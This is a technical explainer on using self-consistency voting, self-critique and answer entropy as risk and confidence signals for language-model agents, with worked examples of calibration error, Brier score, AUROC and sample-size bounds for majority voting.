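# Self-consistency, self-critique and entropy as risk signals for language-model agents

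## What a risk-aware agent computes, and how its signals are judged

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. A language-model agent is a system that uses such a model to read a request, call other software when needed, and return a decision or carry out an action. A language model's wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones, so developers look for signals they can use to distinguish the two before anyone acts on an answer.

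Several risk signals need only extra calls to the model. Self-consistency means sampling several answers to one question and returning the most frequent. The share of samples that give this answer, called the agreement, serves as a measure of confidence. Self-critique uses another model call to score or criticise a candidate answer. Entropy measures how spread out the sampled answers are. A risk-aware agent uses signals like these to choose between answering, asking for help and declining.

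### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the next position.

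Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before softmax. In the notation of *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability of token v is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

where z(v) is the logit of v and the sum runs over all tokens w. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the leading token rises to 0.87, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.51. The order of the tokens stays the same throughout. By convention T = 0 means greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token. Many systems also cut off the tail of very improbable tokens, either by keeping only the k most probable (top-k) or by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p).

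At temperatures above zero, the program draws each token at random, and a different token early on can lead the text to a different conclusion. HackerNoon's *Measuring LLM Reliability With Semantic Entropy in Production Systems*, a developer's account, gives an example in which a content-moderation system classed the same user post as safe, then as borderline, then as a policy violation, on three consecutive runs.

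Many reasoning paths can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all those paths, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) puts it. There are too many paths to compute that sum, so developers estimate it by sampling complete answers and counting how many reach each conclusion. The count depends on the temperature as well as the question. With greedy decoding, all the samples agree on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

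Raising the temperature always spreads the probabilities of a single token more evenly, but it can make whole texts less varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves the first claim and demonstrates the second with a toy model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is nearly a coin flip after a 1 and almost always 0 after a 0. Lowering the temperature makes a first token of 1 more likely, which makes the second token more likely to be a near coin flip. Over part of the temperature range, the two-token texts therefore become more varied as the temperature falls. The effect in this model is small (entropy rises by about 2% as T falls from 0.5 to 0.1), and the paper leaves open how much it matters for real models.

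Most developers pick one temperature and keep it. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) supports this practice for tasks where success means that at least one of K samples is right, because it finds that mixing temperatures usually brings only modest gains over a single temperature tuned to K. Some current models don't let developers choose. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* records the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers who use these models have to accept the variation that the provider's settings produce, or create more by rewording the prompt.

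### The procedure

In its full form the procedure has five steps.

1. Draw several samples for the same prompt and extract the final answer from each.
2. Measure how far the answers disagree, by agreement, by entropy or, for numerical answers, by their variance.
3. Pass the leading answer to a critic, which returns a score or a list of faults.
4. Combine the measurements into one confidence figure or one rule.
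5. Return an answer, ask a person for help, or abstain.

This pattern appeared in developer tutorials in 2026. Hingane's *Building a Risk-Aware AI Agent* applies it to a car-insurance claim for 12,500 dollars. The agent calculates confidence as the agreement minus half of the critic's severity score, and sends any claim with confidence below 0.7 to a person. Hingane set these numbers by hand. The tutorial uses random numbers in place of the model's reasoning and two fixed rules as the critic, so it shows how to connect the parts but gives no evidence that the agent catches errors. The printed output also doesn't match the code. It shows a confidence of 15%, partly because of a penalty for approving a large claim automatically, although the vote had gone against approval. The code as printed would give 45%.

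Researchers have tested parts of the procedure on real models. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) built the sampling part. They drew five samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, took the majority answer and computed the entropy of the five answers. When the entropy exceeded a chosen threshold, their system either abstained or prompted the model again and told it to reason step by step.

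*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes an underwriting agent paired with a critic. The agent reads a company's application for cover, compares it with the insurer's guidelines and drafts a recommendation. The critic then receives the draft and the reasoning behind it, with instructions to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, check every stated fact against the application and list discrepancies. The agent revises its draft once, and a human underwriter makes the binding decision. The system does not use a vote among samples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills both roles, at a temperature of 0.2 for the agent and 0.0 for the critic.

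Roy and Singh tested the system on 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had determined the right decision. Adding the critic raised the share of cases in which the agent reached that decision from 92% to 96%, and reduced the share with unsupported claims in the output from 11.3% to 3.8%. The number of risky applications that the system would have wrongly accepted fell from 18 to 5, which is perhaps the most useful result for an insurer. The critic caught 87% of the real problems, had a false positive rate of 12%, and raised the median processing time from 15 to 20 minutes.

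These are good results for a single round of criticism. However, Roy and Singh compared only manual work, the agent alone and the agent with a critic. They did not test an agent that revised its draft without criticism, so some of the gain may come from the extra pass. The critic could also check the draft against the application and the written guidelines, while a critic of answers to open questions often has no such documents.

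### An example with ten samples

Suppose an agent draws ten samples for one question. Six give answer A, three give B and one gives C. A critic estimates a 0.7 probability that A is right. The developers know from past records that the model is right on half of such questions. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and abstaining scores 0.

The agent could therefore set its confidence in A to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.5. The agreement of 0.6 estimates how often the model produces A at this temperature, with a standard error of about 0.15 for ten samples. The critic's 0.7 is an assessment of A itself. The 0.5 comes from the record on a whole class of questions and doesn't reflect the samples for this one.

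*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance that a model will solve a question, judged before it writes anything, from the chance that one finished answer is right. In the example, these two chances can differ widely. If A is correct, a fresh sample will be right about six times in ten, while answer A is certain to be right. If B is correct, a fresh sample will be right about three times in ten, and answer A is wrong however many samples agree on it.

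With these payoffs, answering is better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.75, so an agent that treated any one of the three figures as that chance would abstain. That could be a mistake, because agreement of 0.6 might correspond to 90% accuracy on questions of this kind, or to 40%. To find out, the developers need many questions with known answers and a way to score the confidence figures against them.

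### Measures of a good confidence figure

In this example, an evaluator has checked whether twenty answers are correct. Ten had a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those were right. The other ten had a confidence of 0.6, and six were right. Overall accuracy is 13 in 20, or 65%.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) define it as requiring that a fraction p of all answers with confidence p be correct. The answers at 0.6 meet this condition, but those at 0.9 are overconfident because their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 0.2.

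A language model can predict the next token of a text with good calibration and still give poor probabilities that its answers are correct, so it matters which of these probabilities an evaluator checks. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish the two kinds of calibration and cite earlier research that found models tend to be fairly well calibrated in both senses after their initial training on text. Later reinforcement learning and the use of long written reasoning can damage this calibration.

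Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch in one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here the two bins have gaps of 0.2 and 0, and each holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.1.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If eight of the ten answers at 0.6 had been right, both bins would have a gap of 0.2, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.2. With all twenty answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero. Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bins and the placement of their borders can change which of two methods scores better.

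The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The score for the twenty answers in the original example is 0.245. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.65 would have produced a better score, 0.2275.

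This happens because the score has three parts. The first is the variance of the outcomes, 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Miscalibration adds 0.02 in this example. Resolution, which measures how well the confidence figures separate easy cases from hard ones, subtracts only 0.0025, because accuracies of 70% and 60% hardly differ. The confidence figures contain some information, but their overconfidence raises the score by more than that information lowers it.

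AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The thirteen right and seven wrong answers form 91 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 28 of them and ties in 45, so the AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55.

Arana and colleagues tested the entropy of five samples on 130 prompts per model and found an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 95% interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77, because the model made few errors and each one strongly affects the result. AUROC varied more by task than by model, from 0.96 for instructions with a checkable format to 0.68 for arithmetic word problems and 0.66 for multiple-choice questions. Lin and colleagues point out that measures which add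 up token probabilities grow with the length of the text. Where long answers are wrong more often, such a measure can reach a high AUROC mostly by tracking length.

The risk-coverage curve shows how much a confidence ranking helps an agent that may abstain. It plots the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. An agent that gives only its answers at 0.9 confidence covers half of the questions with an error rate of 30%. If it gives all twenty answers, the error rate is 35%, so abstaining on half of the questions lowers it by five percentage points.

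A method can be perfectly calibrated yet unable to rank right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model answers ten questions of the kind in the ten-sample example and gets five right. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Another gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.95. With ten equal-width bins, the two methods score as follows.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate at half coverage |
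|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% on average |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0% |

The constant is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an agent choose which questions to answer. Lin and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues both give this as a reason not to report calibration error alone. The other method ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but all ten of its figures exceed 0.75, so an agent that treated them as probabilities would answer every question, earn 5, lose 15 and end at −10. With the constant, the agent would abstain on every question and end at 0.

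An evaluator with labelled data can fix the badly calibrated method by raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.97, which lets through only the five right answers, for a total of 5. The evaluator can also learn a function that converts raw confidence into observed accuracy. Neither fix helps the method with constant confidence, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

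## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of reasoning from a model and takes a vote among their final answers. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning first. Researchers already knew that this helps models solve more word problems, but greedy decoding produces only one chain, and one early mistake can spoil it.

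### The algorithm

The prompt asks for reasoning followed by a final answer, and the temperature is typically between 0.7 and 1.0. Only the final answers count in the vote. The N samples are independent, so a program can request them all at once. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gains were small beyond about 40 samples.

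How a program extracts final answers can matter as much as the number of samples. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, extracted answers from the same stored outputs of a small mathematics model in two ways. When a mathematical checker parsed each output, the vote was right on 54.9% of problems. When a simpler rule kept only the last boxed expression, 36.5% of the outputs had no usable answer and the vote's accuracy fell to 37.4%. If the developer counts all unusable outputs as one shared wrong answer instead of leaving them out of the vote, they form a large block of identical votes against the right answer. Voting is easiest when answers are numbers, option letters or decisions, because a program can tell at once whether two of them match.

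### The vote share as an estimate

An answer's vote share is the fraction of the N samples that give it. It estimates the probability p that a new sample will give that answer. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N.

A developer who uses the vote share as a confidence figure cares about a different quantity, which is whether the answer is right. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the expected squared error of that figure into two parts:

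error = p(1 − p)/N + (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take an answer with p = 0.6. The first part is 0.024 with ten samples and 0.006 with forty. The second part is 0.16 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, and it stays the same however many samples the developer draws. Ten samples have already removed most of the error that sampling can remove.

A small sample also tends to overstate agreement, the vote share of the winning answer, because the program picks the winner after counting the votes. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, proves this for yes/no questions. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, its true agreement is 0.5, but the average measured agreement is 0.69 with five samples and 0.56 with forty. With five samples and two options, agreement cannot fall below 0.6, so 0.6 is the strongest sign of doubt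 possible.

### What the vote converges on

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one with probability 0.6. A majority vote among five samples is right when at least three are right, which has probability 0.683 (0.346 for exactly three, 0.259 for four and 0.078 for five). If the model picks the right option with probability 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.317. With 25 samples the two probabilities become 0.846 and 0.154, and with more samples they approach 1 and 0.

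This is the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, with samples in place of jurors. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, state the general version for any number of options. If the samples are independent given the prompt, and one answer (the mode) is strictly more probable than every other, the vote converges on that answer, whether or not it is correct. On a question whose most probable answer is wrong, accuracy therefore falls towards zero as the samples accumulate, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of self-consistency.

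With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Gui and colleagues give an example with 20 stored responses, of which eight are correct. Suppose a program draws nine of the 20 at random and takes a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all twelve wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give twelve different answers. The model's accuracy on a single sample is 40% in both cases, so the number of correct samples is not enough to predict how well voting will do.

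In practice, voting works better because wrong answers are scattered. Gui and colleagues examined 104 combinations of recent reasoning models and tasks, taking a vote among nine samples. The share of cases in which the vote was right exceeded the share in which over half of the samples were right by a median of 5.8 percentage points.

The most frequent answer is the best guess when the model's own probabilities are the only information available and all wrong answers are equally bad. Voting is then a special case of minimum Bayes risk, a rule that also applies when some wrong answers are worse than others.

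### How many samples are enough

Let A be the model's most probable answer, B another answer, and δ = p(A) − p(B) the gap between their probabilities. To find the chance that B ties or beats A in a vote of N samples, we give each sample a score D of +1 if its answer is A, −1 if it is B, and 0 otherwise. The mean of D is δ. B ties or beats A exactly when the sum S of the N scores is zero or less.

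For any positive number s, S is zero or less exactly when exp(−sS) is at least 1. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 to the mean of that quantity. Because the samples are independent, this gives

P(S ≤ 0) ≤ E[exp(−sS)] = (E[exp(−sD)])^N

D always lies between −1 and 1, and for such a variable Hoeffding's lemma gives E[exp(−sD)] ≤ exp(s²/2 − sδ). The whole bound is therefore exp(N(s²/2 − sδ)). It is smallest at s = δ, where it becomes

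P(S ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−Nδ²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for N gives N = 2 ln(20)/δ², or about 6/δ². With several rival answers, the chance that at least one gets as many votes as A is at most the sum of the chances for each. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains a similar proof. For k possible answers, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give the bound (k − 1) exp(−Nδ²/2), where δ is the lead over the closest rival.

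| Lead δ | Samples for a 5% failure chance, one rival | Same, three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 819 |
| 0.05 | about 2,400 | about 3,300 |

A lead one-sixth as large needs 36 times as many samples. The number of rival answers matters much less, because the required number of samples grows only with its logarithm.

These figures are cautious because the bound holds even for the least favourable pair of probabilities with the given lead. A normal approximation gives a requirement of fewer than 30 samples for answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a little over 800 for probabilities 0.40 and 0.35. Even so, the 5 or 10 samples that developers usually draw can reliably identify the model's most probable answer only when it has a large lead.

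Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the lead, relative to its random variation, tends to be smaller and less stable on the harder problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The lead therefore carries some information about difficulty, since the model had no access to the difficulty labels. They also show that training a model without labels, by rewarding it for matching its own majority answer, enlarges the lead and so reduces the number of samples a vote needs. This training reinforces the majority answer whether or not it is right.

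### Stopping early

A developer doesn't know δ in advance, and a fixed N wastes samples on easy questions. Adaptive methods stop sampling once the answers so far seem to show a clear winner. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) stop when the leading answer's estimated probability of staying ahead is high enough, and Li and colleagues (2024) stop when a window of recent answers shows little disagreement. *CGES* uses confidence scores to compute a probability for each candidate answer and stops when one passes a threshold. Feng, Alonso and colleagues adjust the number of samples dynamically in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

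Suppose a test has a 5% chance of naming the wrong leading answer when a developer runs it once. If she runs it after every sample and stops at the first positive result, the overall error rate exceeds 5%, because each run is another chance for a false positive. An "anytime-valid" test keeps the error rate within its set limit however often she checks.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate is a test for when to stop sampling. After each sample, it compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and then with all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when the leader is convincingly ahead in both comparisons. The chance that this leader differs from the model's most probable answer is at most ε, a level the developer chooses.

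Comparing the leader with all the other answers combined avoids a separate test for each, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose the leader has probability 0.3, the runner-up has 0.1, and sixty other answers have 0.01 each. All the answers except the leader total 0.7, so the simplest version of the test would normally keep sampling, even though the leader is three times as probable as the runner-up. A fuller version tracks several runners-up separately.

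CITE, the method of Ota and colleagues, deals with long tails of rare answers differently. The developer names a target answer r before sampling begins, perhaps from an earlier batch. For each rival a, the method keeps a running total that works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction λ of it that r will turn up before a. After some number of samples the total is

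(1 + λ)^n(r) × (1 − λ)^n(a)

where n(r) and n(a) are the vote counts. If r is no more probable than a, the bet is not in the gambler's favour, and the total has at most a 1 in 60 chance of ever reaching 60, no matter how long the game goes on. The full method averages the totals for several values of λ, because the best value depends on probabilities that the developer doesn't know.

At an error level of 5%, CITE requires the total against the current runner-up to reach 60. In the ten-sample example, with six votes for A and three for B, betting a third of the money each time increases the total from 1 to only 1.66. If the votes kept arriving in the same proportions, the total would reach 60 after about 80 samples.

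A popular answer may also not have appeared yet. CITE therefore computes an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer, which is about 24% after 20 samples and 8% after 80. It stops only when a lower limit on the target's probability exceeds that upper limit. CITE divides the permitted 5% error equally among the total of 60 and the two limits.

The expected number of samples grows roughly as 1/δ² when the lead δ is small, regardless of how many different answers the model might give. Ota and colleagues prove that no procedure with the same guarantee can avoid this growth. Early stopping therefore saves samples when one answer is a clear favourite, but saves very few when the top two are close. When they are exactly tied, a valid test will usually never stop, so a working system also needs a cap on the number of samples.

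Both certificates concern the answer the model gives most often. Ota and colleagues call their guarantee "distinct from answer correctness". One of their examples is emergency triage, where a model scores how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A certificate at the 5% level would limit the chance of reporting a score other than the model's most frequent one, but not the chance that this score is wrong for the patient. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples, that answer's lead is at least 0.8, and the fixed-sample bound requires only ten samples against a single rival. Early stopping therefore draws the fewest samples for the errors that the model repeats most consistently.

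### Weighting votes by confidence

In a plain vote, every sample counts equally. A weighted vote gives each sample a confidence score and returns the answer with the highest total. If the six samples for A in the earlier example scored 0.4 each and the three for B scored 0.9 each, A would total 2.4 and B 2.7, so B would win.

Two methods from 2025 use this idea to get more accuracy from fewer samples. Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), by Taubenfeld and colleagues, weights each vote by the model's confidence in that response. DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, computes confidence from the token probabilities within each chain of reasoning and can remove low-confidence chains before the vote.

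Zhou and colleagues propose a related method that, instead of counting votes, adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct chains behind each answer and discards answers with very low totals. They report that on four mathematics datasets it matched plain self-consistency with at most half as many samples. With equal numbers of samples, it was 1.29% more accurate on average than existing methods.

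Their theory attributes the saving to an estimation error that shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. The rate depends on how many reasoning chains lead to an answer. If an answer has probability 0.6, spread evenly over 1,000 possible chains, 40 samples will uncover only about 2% of that probability. Long reasoning has far more than 1,000 possible chains, so the exponential rate helps little there in practice. The rest of the error depends on whether the model's most probable answer is right, and is the same as in a plain vote.

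A broader test found no reliable gain from weighting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, applied seven confidence-weighted methods to eight models and five benchmarks, giving 280 combinations, with eight samples per question. After correction for the number of tests, none beat plain majority voting significantly. Without the correction, only five reached the 5% level, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

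Part of the explanation may be that a confidence score can separate easy questions from hard ones without showing which of several conflicting answers to one question is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) credits this distinction to Taubenfeld and colleagues. A score can improve a vote only if it helps separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A score that is high for every sample of an easy question and low for every sample of a hard one can have a good AUROC across questions and still never change which answer wins. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that all the signals they tested could distinguish between answers to the same question to some extent.

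Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, did find a gain, under rather different conditions. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, at a high temperature of 1.5, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group's vote went to its majority answer by default, but the more the answers within a group differed, the more of its vote went to groups with similar reasoning. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%.

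The baseline in that comparison was a vote among the 16 groups that counted ties as errors, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties. The setting also left much more room for improvement than Althoubi's. The samples disagreed appreciably on two-thirds of the questions, while most of Althoubi's models were larger and ran at a temperature of 0.6.

Althoubi's result is also limited. The study used only eight samples per vote, and it tested weighting but not discarding low-confidence samples, which DeepConf can do. A plain vote is still a reasonable default for a developer who draws five or ten samples from a capable model.

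### When voting lowers accuracy

Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The study used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with at least 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, it compared the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among 64.

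Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose slightly, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama. The shares were similar, at 60.3% and 65.6%, on the subset of 151 questions that Bahuguna used to test hypotheses fixed in advance.

Six imaginary questions show how voting can lower accuracy on most questions while raising the average. On five of them, the model gives the right answer in 10% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 60%, so a large vote takes accuracy from 0.10 to nearly zero. On the sixth, the model gives the right answer in 45% of samples and the other three options share the rest equally, so the vote takes accuracy from 0.45 to nearly 1. Average accuracy across all six rises from 0.158 to about 0.167. In Bahuguna's data, the worst losses on individual questions were 47 points for Qwen and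 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

A model with low accuracy will almost inevitably show a high share of harmed questions. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, and on most of those a single sample had some chance of being right, which voting removed. The average gain from voting is perhaps more useful to a developer, and it was not reliably positive for Qwen. On the 151 test questions its accuracy was 0.318 with or without voting, so its entire average gain came from the 47 easier questions that Bahuguna had used to form the hypotheses.

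A developer who knew in advance which questions benefit from voting could vote only on those. Choosing the best number of samples for each question, with knowledge of the right answers, would give an accuracy of 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama. These figures overstate the achievable accuracy because the same samples determine both the best number and its measured accuracy. Bahuguna estimates the realistic room for improvement over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

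Bahuguna tried to capture some of this with an agreement gate, which drew eight samples and returned their most frequent answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise it took a vote among 64. Accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost exactly the same as voting with 64 samples every time, but the gate needed only 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama. No other setting of the gate was meaningfully more accurate, and neither was a gate that used token entropy.

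The gate's design partly explains this. When six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 will usually produce the same answer, so stopping early can hardly change the accuracy. To do better, a gate would have to detect questions on which the most frequent answer is wrong, and agreement was little help in detecting them. The table shows how often the most frequent answer was right at each level of agreement.

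| Agreement among all samples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement raised Qwen's chance of a right answer to only about one half and made no clear difference for Llama. Bahuguna withdrew an earlier explanation of this failure and now calls the failure an open problem. Althoubi suggests that extended reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match more often, but that cannot explain these results because neither model uses extended reasoning.

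Both models are small by current standards, and Llama's single-sample accuracy of 0.273 is barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. GPQA's wrong options are also designed to be plausible, which makes a model more likely to settle on one of them. Bahuguna tried to extend the study to three reasoning models, but one was unavailable from the hosting service and the other two needed more output than the budget allowed.

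Althoubi supplies part of the missing comparison by testing Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched on and off, so that each model serves as its own control. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of eight samples were right, where a vote may fail. On GPQA Diamond, switching reasoning on reduced the share of such questions from 47.0% to 33.9% for Qwen3-8B. Across two model sizes and five benchmarks, the average share fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. This measure differs from Bahuguna's share of harmed questions, because a right answer with three votes out of eight can still win. Still, the drop suggests that the figures of 56.6% and 65.7% would be too high for a model that reasons at length.

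Stronger models also gain less from voting. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, going from 9 to 17 votes raised average accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.56 points on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for five-sample votes on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Small models gained 3.9 to 4.9 points, though voting also spoiled many of their correct answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58. Frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of the questions. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and spoiled none. On most of the questions that the frontier models missed, all five samples gave the same wrong answer.

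## Measuring disagreement with entropy and variance

Agreement depends only on the share of samples that give the most common answer. If six of ten samples give A, agreement is 0.6 whether the other four all give B or give four different answers. Entropy depends on the whole distribution of answers, and the variance of numerical answers also depends on how far apart they are. A developer can compute entropy over final answers, tokens, whole texts, or groups of texts with the same meaning. For the same question, one of these entropies can be near zero while another is high.

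### Entropy over final answers

The entropy of a set of answers with probabilities p(a) is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy, H, is the average surprise at seeing an answer, where surprise is −log p(a) and is larger for less probable answers. Natural logarithms give H in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K possible answers are equally probable.

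In the ten-sample example, A, B and C have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.3065 + 0.3612 + 0.2303 = 0.898 nats, or 1.295 bits. If all four votes against A had gone to B, the entropy would have been 0.673 nats. If they had gone to four different answers, it would have been 1.228 nats. On a yes/no question, each level of agreement corresponds to one entropy, so agreement and entropy rank questions identically and have the same AUROC.

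Entropy describes the question, not any particular answer. It would still be 0.898 nats if the agent returned B, so it can't help the agent choose between A and B.

*Semi-CoT*, a training method in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), applies this measure to sampled chains of reasoning. It puts the final answers into a standard form, groups them and computes the entropy of the groups. When the entropy is low, it treats the majority answer as correct and uses a chain that led to it for training. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the entropy is also low, so the method treats that answer as correct.

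### Variance for numerical answers

Suppose an agent estimates the cost of a repair five times and gets 100, 102, 98, 101 and 400. No two estimates match exactly, so the entropy over answers is at its maximum of 1.609 nats, although four of the five nearly agree.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Here the mean is 160.2, which is far from every estimate, and the standard deviation is 119.9. (Many programs divide by N − 1 instead of N, which gives 134.) Without the 400, the standard deviation would be 1.5. Squaring gives the outlier so much weight that a developer who sees only a standard deviation of 120 can't tell this case from one in which all five estimates are far apart.

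The median is 101, and the median distance from it is 1. These figures describe the four similar estimates well but don't show the fifth, which could be the important one if it includes a damaged part that the others left out. Another option is to group estimates that lie within, say, 5% of each other and compute the entropy of the groups. Groups of four and one give an entropy of 0.50 nats, which reflects both the near-agreement and the exception.

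The standard deviation also depends on scale. A spread of 120 is large for a repair that costs 100 and negligible for one that costs 100,000, so a fixed threshold should apply to a relative measure, such as the standard deviation divided by the median.

### Entropy over tokens and whole texts

Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for the next token. The three tokens in the earlier softmax example have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which give an entropy of 0.83 nats. The mean token entropy of a text is the average over all its positions. Calculating it requires only one sample, but it also requires token probabilities, which many services return for only a few of the most probable tokens at each position.

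The sequence log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the program chose. Every token adds a negative or zero term, so longer texts tend to score lower. A text of five tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of −0.53 and a probability of 0.59. A text of fifty such tokens has a log-probability of −5.3 and a probability of 0.005, even though each token is just as probable.

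Predictive entropy over texts is the average of −log p(s) over all texts s that the model could write. Nobody can list them all, so a program averages over N samples instead, a method that *Last Step Matters* (2026) attributes to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Malinin and Gales (2021) reduce the effect of length by dividing each sample's log-probability by its number of tokens, L:

H ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(s) / L(s)

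This length-normalised entropy is the same for the two texts above, but averaging can hide a low probability on one decisive word. For example, a 50-token answer might have 49 tokens with probability 0.99 and one, a person's name, with probability 0.3. Its average surprise is 0.034 nats per token. A text in which every token has probability 0.95 averages 0.051, so the answer with the uncertain name appears more certain.

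The entropy over whole texts equals the expected sum of the token entropies in a sampled text. So if every token entropy is close to zero, a short text can hardly vary from sample to sample.

All of these measures count differences in wording as uncertainty. A model that answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" on three runs has given the same answer each time, but its predictive entropy treats the three responses as different.

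### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues (2023) proposed semantic entropy to deal with this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further and tested it widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. For each pair of answers, test whether the first implies the second and whether the second implies the first. A small classifier trained to recognise such implications can do this, as can a general language model.
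3. Put two answers in the same group only if the implication holds in both directions.
4. Give each group a probability. This is either the sum of its texts' probabilities, divided by the total for all sampled texts, or simply the group's share of the samples.
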